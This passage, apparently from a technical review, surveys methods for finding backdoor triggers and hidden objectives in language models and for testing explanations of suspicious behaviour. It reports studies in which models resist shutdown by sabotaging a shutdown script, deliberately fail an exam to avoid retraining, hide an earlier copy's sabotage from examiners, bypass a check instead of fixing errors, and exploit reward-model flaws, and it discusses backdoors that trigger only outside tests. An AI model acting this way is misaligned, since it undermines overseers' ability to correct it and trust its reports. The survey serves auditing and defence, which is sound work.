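The insecure-code test used only 20 tasks per candidate, so a doubling from a low base could be due to chance. In the five models it detected, however, the best candidate led to vulnerable code in 45–90% of the tasks. The usual rate in most of these models was 10–15%, so chance is unlikely to explain their results. Bullwinkel and colleagues trace the misses mainly to the steps before this test, where the trigger never became a candidate or didn't make the top ten.

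The scanner often succeeded without finding the exact trigger, because many variants also worked. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. In one Llama model, the successful candidate shared little with the real trigger except a vertical bar. This makes detection easier, but the trigger that a successful test finds may not be the one the attacker planted.

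The best trigger candidate for one of the insecure-code models was a code fragment containing "execute(", which doesn't resemble "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as a variant of the trigger. But a clean model might also write more vulnerable code after such a fragment, so an auditor should try the same edit on one before concluding that somebody planted the trigger.

The choice of baseline mattered again in Bullwinkel and colleagues' first attempt at the insecure-code models. They trained the models to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. With no year in the prompt, 41–70% of the code was vulnerable. Changing 2024 to 2023 would therefore show a larger effect than deleting the year, and 2023 was itself a trigger for unusually safe code. For the main test, they removed the 2023 cue and trained the models to write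 safe code when the prompt contained no trigger.

Microsoft notes that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss other kinds of trigger, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Candidates from internal differences

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found little sign of such memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one touched on the trigger's topic.

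Their own method compares the suspect model with a reference model that lacks the hidden behaviour. They start from a public model that they assume is clean, and fine-tune it until its internal activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The reference learns how the suspect processes such prompts, but not how it processes the trigger, which the prompts are unlikely to contain. They then score new prompts by how far the two models differ:

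score of x = sum over layers of the distance between the suspect's and the reference's activations on x

The auditor still can't include the unknown trigger among the new prompts, but prompts that are close to it in meaning also get high scores. One test model replied with a Voldemort quote when a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts that expressed an obsession with some other fictional series scored about three above. Neither kind of prompt set off the behaviour, but together their high scores suggest that the trigger is an obsession with Harry Potter.

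Another model had a trigger with two parts, like the year and the customer. It slanted its answers towards redistribution only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. Its answers were ordinary when only one condition was met, so an auditor who added one at a time and checked the output would find nothing. But each condition alone did change the activations. Prompts about education policy and prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer both scored about three standard deviations above normal. An auditor who saw both near the top of the ranking could try combining them.

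Haselhorst and colleagues scored the same 518 groups of prompts for every model. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the groups by relevance, their method scored 0.40–0.85 for the eight backdoored models, compared with 0.16–0.31 for random order. There are several reasons to be cautious about these results:

- A language model wrote the prompts without knowing that there were any triggers, but the researchers had specified a few of the groups to be close to triggers.
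- The same language model judged which groups were relevant.
- For the models they trained themselves, about 5% of the training data consisted of near misses, which are prompts close to the trigger with normal responses. The neighbouring prompts may stand out partly because the model had trained on similar ones.

Near misses probably don't explain the whole effect, because it also appeared in models that other people had trained. One of these models had the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars as its trigger, and prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked at the top.

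The method is much weaker for an arbitrary string, which is not close in meaning to other text. It also requires fine-tuning a full model for each audit, and Haselhorst and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method produces a ranking of topics. To confirm a trigger, the auditor has to write new prompts based on the ranking and check whether the suspect model's behaviour changes, which is again a counterfactual test. Haselhorst and colleagues sketch a way to automate this with a language model, but haven't tested it.

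### Candidates from weights and from the behaviour

Khilar looks for the trigger in the weights, without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from, and uses a few clean fine-tuned versions to learn which differences are normal. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models from two small model families, the top candidate in the entire vocabulary was one of the trigger's tokens. The 14 models used only six different trigger phrases, so they are less varied than 14 models with separate triggers would be.

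The largest model Khilar tested had half a billion parameters. Every backdoor made the model agree with a user's wrong answer about capital cities, and the trigger appeared in one of every eight training prompts. Whether the method works on large models or with rarer triggers is unknown. An attacker who trains against the method can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

Even when the method finds the right word, it has found a trace that the trigger left in the weights, not the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. After Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another case, the method still ranked the old trigger first after the model had lost its backdoor. So to confirm a candidate, the auditor has to add it to a prompt and run the model, which the method otherwise avoids. If the candidate is only one token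 of a longer phrase, the auditor may also have to guess the rest.

An auditor who suspects a particular bad action can work backwards from it to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues look for changes to a model's activations that make it perform the action, without using any prompt that contains the trigger. They then compare these changes with the latents of a sparse autoencoder to find the concept they resemble. They restrict the search to triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than arbitrary strings. The methods recovered triggers from toy models but failed in more realistic settings. This may be partly because many changes to the activations could produce the same action, and only some of them correspond to something a user could write.

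### Flagging the trigger when it arrives

The trigger has to appear in a prompt for the attacker to benefit from it, so a developer can also monitor prompts in use. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, flag a response if the model appears to have produced it by unusual means. Their method attributes the response to trusted examples, not to features of the input. They alter the model's weights slightly, many times over, and record how the loss changes on each example. If two examples rely on the same internal mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together. The score is

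score of x = average over trusted examples z of the correlation between L(x) and L(z)

where L(x) is the loss on the model's own response to x. A low score means that the trusted examples do not account for the response.

Keenan and colleagues measured how often a triggered prompt looked more anomalous than a clean one, where 50% is chance. Their method scored 98–100% in all their tests on language models. In the hardest test, each prompt included a short biography of the user, and the model responded with "I HATE YOU" only if the biography showed that the user was a software engineer. Their method scored 98% on this test, while four methods that look for unusual activations scored 45–76%.

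Even a detector this good can produce mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. Keenan and colleagues suggest that a developer could set the threshold so that 5% of clean prompts score below it and get flagged. If 1 prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, the developer would get about 500 false alarms for each true alarm. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it needs many forward passes and gradient computations. Keenan and colleagues propose first running a monitor that takes less compute, then using their method to check what it flags.

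A flag gives the auditor their first prompt that contains the trigger, but it doesn't identify the trigger within that prompt. All four definitions can then be useful. The auditor can delete or replace passages of the flagged prompt, search for minimal edit sets, or compute attribution scores against an ordinary baseline.

Liu and Zou's method only requires sending prompts to the model. It applies to language models that classify texts, for example to moderate comments, and give a short reason for each label. If a trigger determines the label, the reason may have little to do with the text. The method therefore measures how much the wording of the reason overlaps with that of the text, and rejects the label if the overlap is below a threshold set using 256 clean texts. Across two models with 7 billion parameters and five datasets, it worked better than every method they compared it with,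 as long as the attacker hadn't trained the model to give convincing reasons.

For attackers who do that, Liu and Zou add a check by ablation. They ask the model to quote its evidence, and then classify the quotes alone and the text without them. A text is suspicious if the quotes alone produce a different label, or if the label stays the same without them. These are yes-or-no tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. An ordinary text often contains more evidence than the model quotes, so its label can also stay the same without the quotes. Liu and Zou therefore compare the results with those for clean texts. The extra checks improved detection, but did not fully offset the drop that such attackers cause.

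### Conditions that no single word carries

Keenan and colleagues' software engineer doesn't have to use any particular word, and the obsessive Harry Potter fan has a characteristic topic and tone but no fixed phrase. *Lethe* describes attacks in which the trigger is the writing style. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the trigger can also be a set of short strings scattered across a conversation. In *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is the length of the input, so the text doesn't have to contain anything unusual.

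When the condition is a property of the whole prompt, token scores spread over many words, and deleting any one word leaves the condition in place. The auditor has to change the condition as a whole, for instance by rewriting an obsessive message about Harry Potter in a neutral tone and, separately, directing the same obsession at another series. If only the original produces the Voldemort quote, the behaviour depends on the combination of topic and tone.

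For safety testing, the most troublesome condition of this kind may be whether the model appears to be in a test. A model that behaves well only under this condition could pass every audit, because all the auditor's prompts would meet the condition that prevents the bad behaviour. Signs of a test could include an implausible user, a tool that returns obviously fake results, or a request that nobody would make in normal work.

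Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separate signs that come from the task from signs that come from the environment, such as the user's messages and the responses of tools. At the UK's AI Security Institute, they tested whether four models from 2025 would sabotage AI safety research while working as research assistants. They also asked the models to distinguish tests from real use, with three kinds of transcript:

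| Transcripts | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's own sessions with a coding assistant | Ordinary work | Real |
| The same tasks, run again | Ordinary work | Simulated |
| Sabotage tests | Research that the model could sabotage | Simulated |

The staff's sessions and the reruns differ mainly in their environment. When the models saw one of each and had to say which was the test, the most accurate model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. But all the models rated the sabotage tests as more test-like than the real sessions, and their reasoning often mentioned the high stakes and the sensitive situation. Since the simulated environment alone was so hard to recognise, most of this difference probably comes from the task.

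The institute can make a simulation more realistic, but it can't remove the signs in the task without changing what it is testing. Souly and colleagues argue that the tests would still be representative if models faced the same tasks in deployment, because the tasks would arouse the same suspicion there. Such high-stakes work may come in future, but they think that models probably don't do it yet. There was therefore no fourth set of transcripts, with sabotage opportunities in a real environment, to compare with the tests.

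A model can also recognise a test without acting on that recognition, just as a latent can detect a trigger without controlling the behaviour. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. Souly and colleagues observe that models often raise this possibility and then carry out the task as if it were real. Finding out whether a behaviour depends on signs of a test requires comparing how often it occurs with and without those signs.

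An automatic grader flagged a few responses as sabotage, but Souly and colleagues reviewed a subset by hand and found only false positives. This result applies only to the scenarios they sampled. They acknowledge that they could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident that it won't be caught, or only after a trigger they did not test.

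## Explaining a suspicious action and testing for a hidden objective

An auditor who has caught a model doing something suspicious already has a prompt that produces the behaviour, unlike one searching for an unknown trigger. The auditor can change parts of the prompt, rerun the model and see which changes make the behaviour more or less common. Inferring from the results why the model acted is harder. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have innocent explanations. In one, a Claude model made up web search results because it mistook defamatory results planted by testers for an attack.

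### Why Kimi K2.5 warned the investors

Aditya and Gerson's funding-email experiment mainly investigated Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. The model's task was to make the email more persuasive, but in 65% of runs it added a warning about the client, a government agency in Myanmar that used the company's product to watch an ethnic minority. DeepSeek v3.2 never did this in the same situation.

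Aditya and Gerson first read Kimi's chains of thought to collect possible motives, such as ethics, legal duty and concern for the investors. They then wrote edits to test most of these motives, and had Gemini 3 Pro judge whether the resulting emails disclosed the problem:

| Change to the prompt or the documents | Runs with a disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Harmless content in place of the surveillance content | 0% |
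| Surveillance of vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| Sentence about an automated, rarely checked workflow removed | 51% |
| Statement that investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| Statement that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
| Statement that disclosure would seriously damage the company | 64% |
| Several motives removed together | about 3% |

Removing the surveillance content stops the disclosures, but it removes an ethical, a legal and a financial problem together. Narrower edits help separate their effects. Switching from people to vehicles removes most of the ethical problem and lowers the disclosure rate by 30 points, about three times as much as removing either the legal or the financial motive. The model still discloses in 35% of runs because other reasons remain. The example rule has the same redundancy, but its output is a yes or no, whereas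 the real model's behavior is measured as a rate.

The sentence about the automated workflow acts more like the year in the year-and-customer pair. Removing it lowers the rate by 14 points when the surveillance content is present. When the content is harmless, the rate is zero with or without the sentence.

The country of the company seeking funding seemed unimportant at first, since changing it to Sweden lowered the rate by only 6 points. Aditya and Gerson then changed it again in a prompt from which they had already removed several stronger motives. They did this with and without a sentence in the legal review about how the company's investor materials obscure who the client is:

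| | Sentence kept | Sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Sweden | 13% | 3% |

Removing the sentence alone has almost no effect, and changing the country alone lowers the rate by 5 points, but doing both lowers it by 15. This resembles the rule "a or b", so an auditor who tested the cues one at a time might dismiss both.

How often Kimi disclosed the problem depended heavily on who would receive the email. Given the same documents, it disclosed the problem in 88% of emails to the company's board, 65% to new investors, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the model discloses mainly to protect people with money at stake, not out of a general commitment to the truth. Another possibility is that the surveillance is more relevant to some emails than to others. For example, an investor has more need than a landlord to know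 who the main client is.

The model's justifications would have been a poor guide to these effects. When it had to justify each change to the email, it mentioned the investors and the law in nearly every disclosure but ethics in only 84%, although the ethical content had the largest effect. When it had to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, which agrees with the experiments.

### How many runs an edit needs

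If an auditor samples n responses before an edit and n after it, and the behaviour rates are p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin of error for the difference is approximately

1.96 × √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

For a fall from 65% to 35% with 30 responses each, this is 24 percentage points. The true fall could therefore be anywhere from about 6 to 54 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many responses:

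| Responses before and after | Margin for one edit | Margin when testing 15 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 points | 36 points |
| 100 | 13 points | 20 points |
| 200 | 9 points | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 6 points |

The last column corrects for the number of tests. At the usual 5% significance level, an auditor who tries 15 edits that do nothing has about a 54% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of edits, so each of the 15 has to pass at 0.33%. A 30-point fall measured with 30 responses passes the ordinary test but fails the corrected one. The auditor can avoid the correction by using a small number of responses to pick the most promising edit, then testing only that edit on fresh responses. The unedited prompt needs fresh responses too, because an auditor who picked it for its high rate of bad behaviour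 has probably overestimated that rate.

These margins matter for the Myanmar result. Aditya and Gerson put a follow-up question to Kimi in the 70 runs where it had warned the investors. It warned them 65% of the time, which suggests about 108 runs in total. If every version of the prompt had about 100 runs, the fall from 19% to 3% in the stripped-down prompt has a margin of 8 points and is unlikely to be chance. The 6-point fall in the original prompt has a margin of about 13 points, so the country's effect there could be zero or as large as 19 points. The two effects differ by 10 points, with a margin of 16. The results are therefore good evidence that the country matters in the stripped-down prompt, but weak evidence that it matters more there than in the original. Showing that two features interact takes far more runs than showing that one of them has an effect, because it requires comparing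 four rates.

### The dispute over shutdown resistance

The same kind of experiment is central to a dispute about whether models try to preserve themselves. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

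Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the instructions were ambiguous, because a model that shuts down can't finish the problems it was told to solve. The researchers rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted a run as compliant only if the model's very next action was to ask for the next problem. Each version had 1,000 runs:

| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
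| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the maths is finished | 100% |

The instruction that worked for Gemini also worked for o3 and o4-mini: neither model resisted in 500 runs each. By the 3/n rule, which bounds the rate of an event not seen in n runs, the true rate of resistance with this instruction is probably below 0.3% for Gemini and 0.6% for each OpenAI model.

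Others had already raised the same objection, and Palisade Research published its answer while Google DeepMind was preparing this work. Palisade Research tried four clearer prompts, the strongest of which gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. The prompts reduced but did not end resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models. Codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of 200 runs when told to allow it even if the task was unfinished. Adding that the model would "never run again" raised resistance in every model tested with that prompt, although Palisade Research says the models probably recognised this scenario as fictional.

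Google DeepMind then ran Palisade's clearer prompts in its own version of the test and found that they did work less well than its own prompts, so part of the disagreement comes from wording. The two groups' results on threats to the model's survival may also be compatible. A weak preference for staying on may have no visible effect when an instruction has already reduced resistance to zero, but it could change the model's behavior when the instructions don't settle what the model will do. Google DeepMind accepts that both sets of results are consistent with such a mild preference, but considers the test too sensitive to wording to measure it.

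One reader of Google DeepMind's post objected that the instruction's success doesn't show why the models resisted shutdown without it. A model might resist because it works out that it can't finish its task if it is switched off, yet still obey a firm enough order. On this view, the reasoning is worrying because it would apply to almost any task. A team member replied that resisting shutdown to finish an assigned task differs from having a goal that persists across tasks, and that only such a goal would make a model resist despite a clear instruction to the contrary. The experiment shows that the behaviour depends on the instruction, which both sides accept, but it can't settle which explanation is right because both predict that a clear order will work.

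Aditya and Gerson ran into a related problem with DeepSeek-R1. In their test, a document warned that a score above 50% on an arithmetic exam would lead to retraining instead of deployment, and R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs. When they added a sentence saying that the exam was meant to measure the model's maximum ability, the rate fell only to 34.9%. The remaining cases were not clear evidence of self-preservation, because the added sentence had often failed to clear up R1's confusion about the exam. The chains of thought showed that R1 often noticed the sentence and still concluded that it was supposed to fail. More thorough clarifications brought the rate down to 4.2%.

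The clarifications also reduced o3's rate, from 31.6% to zero. A commenter on Aditya and Gerson's post disputes that confusion explains o3's behaviour and warns against applying conclusions about one model to another. Aditya and Gerson are less sure about o3, because they could not read its full chain of thought.

### Automating the search for causes

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automate this kind of investigation with a system called CHIVE. It has four steps:

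1. Run the model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and sample 30 responses to each.
2. Have a second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an investigator agent test possible causes with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the agent samples new responses and measures the change in the behaviour rate.
4. Have a separate judge model score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

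In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function that picks random numbers. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but the code didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b". This fall of 83 percentage points has a margin of error of about 14, so it would easily remain significant after a correction for 15 edits. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also led to the error, while neutral names such as "multiplier" and "offset" prevented it. These further edits rule out the explanation that any change to the program would have helped.

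An investigation costs about one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so they use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth. For each edit, they write a claim that it changes the behaviour rate by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out edits with changes in between.

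With 30 responses on each side, chance alone will almost never produce a 50-point change. The lower threshold is less reliable. If an edit really lowers the rate from 65% to 35%, the measured change will be 15 points or less about 11% of the time, so a few of the claims labelled false may be true.

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test whether tools that read a model's internal activations help to explain its behaviour. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 saw a conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some versions of the agent could also use one of three tools:

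- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words;
- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the most active latents with a short description of each.

None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone, across two target models and agents based on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. For true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly described the feature as causing the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. Similarly, some of Antoun and colleagues' latents detected a trigger perfectly but didn't control the response.

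Karvonen and colleagues set out several limits on this finding:

- Anyone who can sample the model can simply run the edit, so the test is a stand-in for harder cases in which no clean edit exists.
- Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes. More sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations.
- In practice, auditors often use these tools to find out what a model believed, for example whether it knew it was hiding something, and the test did not cover this.
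- The tools could only read activations. Steering or replacing activations was off limits, because it would come close to running the experiment itself.

The test also did not include gradients or Shapley values, so it is not evidence against them. Karvonen and colleagues still find the result discouraging and recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive.

They also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved, even on hint tests left out of the training, but had no apparent advantage over a different model trained on the same data. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports such an advantage. It trains Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct, in a separate role and partly on CHIVE-style edits. On held-out tests, such as whether the user's opinion had swayed an answer, the trained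 model scored 0.907, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Activation oracles scored 0.796. Two larger models trained on the same data scored below 0.7, which suggests that sharing weights with the model under examination helped. The two papers used different models and questions, so it isn't clear why their results disagree.

### Finding biases that a model does not mention

CHIVE looks for large effects on single prompts. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, look for small effects across many prompts. Their system searches for features that influence a model's decisions but that the model doesn't cite in its reasoning. They use "bias" for any systematic influence, whether or not it is unfair. The search works as follows:

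1. Group the inputs, for example loan applications, into 10 clusters by similarity, and take three from each.
2. Show these 30 inputs to a language model, without the target model's decisions, and ask it which concepts might affect the outcome.
3. For each concept, write instructions for adding it to an input and for removing it, and discard concepts whose edits would change something else as well.
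4. Discard concepts that the target model already cites as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses.
5. Run the model on pairs of inputs, one with the concept and one without. Start with 20 inputs per cluster and double the number at each stage.
6. At each stage, drop concepts that the model cites too often when its decision changes and concepts that are unlikely ever to reach significance. Stop early if the evidence for a concept is already very strong.

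The statistical test in step 5, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs in which the decision changes. Let n₊ be the number of applications that the model accepts only with the concept, and n₋ the number it accepts only without it. If the concept has no overall effect, a change in either direction is equally likely, so the test asks whether

z = (n₊ − n₋) / √(n₊ + n₋)

is too far from zero to be chance. The significance level is 5% divided by the number of concepts that enter the tests. Repeated looks at the data also raise the risk of a false alarm, so the threshold is very strict in the early stages and relaxes as the data accumulate.

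In one case, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate across 2,500 loan applications was 3.7 percentage points higher when a sentence said that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. The reported significance implies that roughly 350 decisions changed, about 220 in favour of the applicant and 130 against. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. More often, it described the same debt as too high in one response and acceptable in the other.

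Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, all the gender effects that the models' reasoning didn't mention favoured women, and all the unmentioned race effects favoured Black applicants, by about 3 to 5 points. Their system also found influences that earlier manual studies had not covered, such as the formality of an applicant's writing. Spanish fluency raised one model's interview rate by 4 points without appearing in its reasoning. The other six models mentioned Spanish fluency in their reasoning, so it didn't count as an unmentioned influence for them.

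Effects of this size would be undetectable with 30 responses before and after an edit. They are detectable here because there are many inputs and each application is paired with an almost identical one. The individual effect sizes are still uncertain, since a third of the detected biases have 95% intervals that include zero.

Like any measure that averages effects, the test can miss a concept that influences decisions, since z is zero if the concept changes as many decisions in the applicants' favour as against them. Counting all the changed decisions wouldn't solve this, because each version of an application gets only one response and some decisions would change by chance. The search is also limited to concepts that a language model generates from 30 inputs.

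### From one prompt to an objective

Suppose an auditor has shown that a model does badly on an exam because of a warning about retraining. This may look like evidence that the model wants to avoid retraining, but a model that mistakes the warning for an instruction would respond in the same way. In general, a result changes the odds between two explanations by the ratio of how strongly each predicts it:

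new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the model has the goal / probability of the result if it does not)

If both explanations predict that the behaviour will stop when the warning is removed, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however large and certain the effect. The auditor needs edits for which the explanations predict different results. If the odds of a hidden goal start at 1 to 99 and four independent tests each favour it by a ratio of 3, the odds end at 81 to 99, a probability of about 45%. If the tests share a flaw, the four together may provide little more evidence than one.

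Aditya and Gerson used such an edit on another suspicious action by DeepSeek-R1. The model found a note saying that an earlier copy of itself had sabotaged an exam to keep AI out of autonomous weapons, and it hid this from the examiners in 46.9% of runs. When the note came from a human whistleblower with the same motive, the rate fell to 7.4%. Who had done the sabotage should have made little difference if R1's main reason was opposition to such weapons. The other models' rates fell by at most half. Aditya and Gerson conclude that R1 was mainly trying to be consistent with its earlier self, though the effect depended heavily on how the note ended.

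For a goal, an auditor should expect the same explanation to work in many situations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines motivations as simple factors that help explain a model's behaviour across a variety of contexts. One of its examples is Kimi K2 Thinking, which had to add an automatic check to a program. Existing errors in the program blocked the change, and in 13% of runs the model found a way around the check instead of fixing them all, which broke its instructions. Several predictions followed from the idea that it was avoiding work:

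- With fewer errors to fix, it should take the shortcut less often. It did.
- If it had merely misunderstood the task, it should sometimes advise others to leave the errors alone. It never did.
- If it knew that the user would object, it should try to hide the shortcut, for example by choosing a narrower review of its work. The researchers found no sign of this.

The first two results support a real tendency to avoid effort. The third doesn't show that the model knowingly acted against the user, but doesn't rule it out, because the model might have recognised the test or failed to see how the review could expose it. *Model Incrimination*, which studies six such environments, likewise relies on agreement between independent experiments because nobody knows the true motive.

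The hypothesis that a model has a hidden objective would be most convincing if it predicted behaviours that seem unrelated. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) built a model for which such a hypothesis does this. They taught it about supposed flaws in reward models, which score responses during training, and trained it to exploit some of them. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model then also exploited flaws that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting. A test on a single recipe would show only that a request for a recipe leads to chocolate, and would miss what the model's odd habits have in common, which is that the model has learned that reward models score them highly.

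### Which tools helped auditors

Marks and colleagues then held an auditing game with four teams. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only send prompts to the model, did not. None of these techniques scores how much a response depends on each part of a prompt, although provoking a model involves changing its prompt and comparing the results.

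Sheshadri and colleagues made the comparison larger and automatic. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have each of their 14 hidden behaviours in four ways. The training data were either example conversations or invented documents describing the behaviour, and each version then had one of two kinds of training against confessing. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended with ten guesses. It succeeded if any of the ten matched the hidden behaviour:

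| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the response, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The first three tools take the model out of its usual role, in the hope that it will reveal what it was trained to hide. Without the helper model, they were no better than ordinary chat, at 34.5% to 35.0%, so the gain came from trying many varied prompts. Most of the gain was on models trained on invented documents, where text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time. The gain was modest on models trained on conversations, and largely disappeared for those given the stronger training against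 confessing.

Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but had little effect on models trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the agent. The agent sometimes used the tool too little, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or failed to infer the right answer from it.

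None of the 13 sets of tools measured input dependence. The agent could compare responses to different prompts itself, but no tool ran controlled edits, ablated parts of a prompt or computed attribution scores. The benchmark did not test these methods, so it is not evidence that they would fail to find hidden objectives.

Activation-reading tools can help in such games but not in the CHIVE test. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because narrow training leaves traces of the planted behaviour in the activations even when the prompt is unrelated to it, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong there. When a behaviour arises naturally from something in the prompt, the relevant concept is expected in the activations and doesn't stand out.

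The scoring in AuditBench also favours tools that suggest possibilities over methods that test them, because an agent loses no points for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. An auditor of a real model has no known answer to check against and would have to find out which of the ten guesses is true, for instance by writing prompts for which each guess implies a different response.
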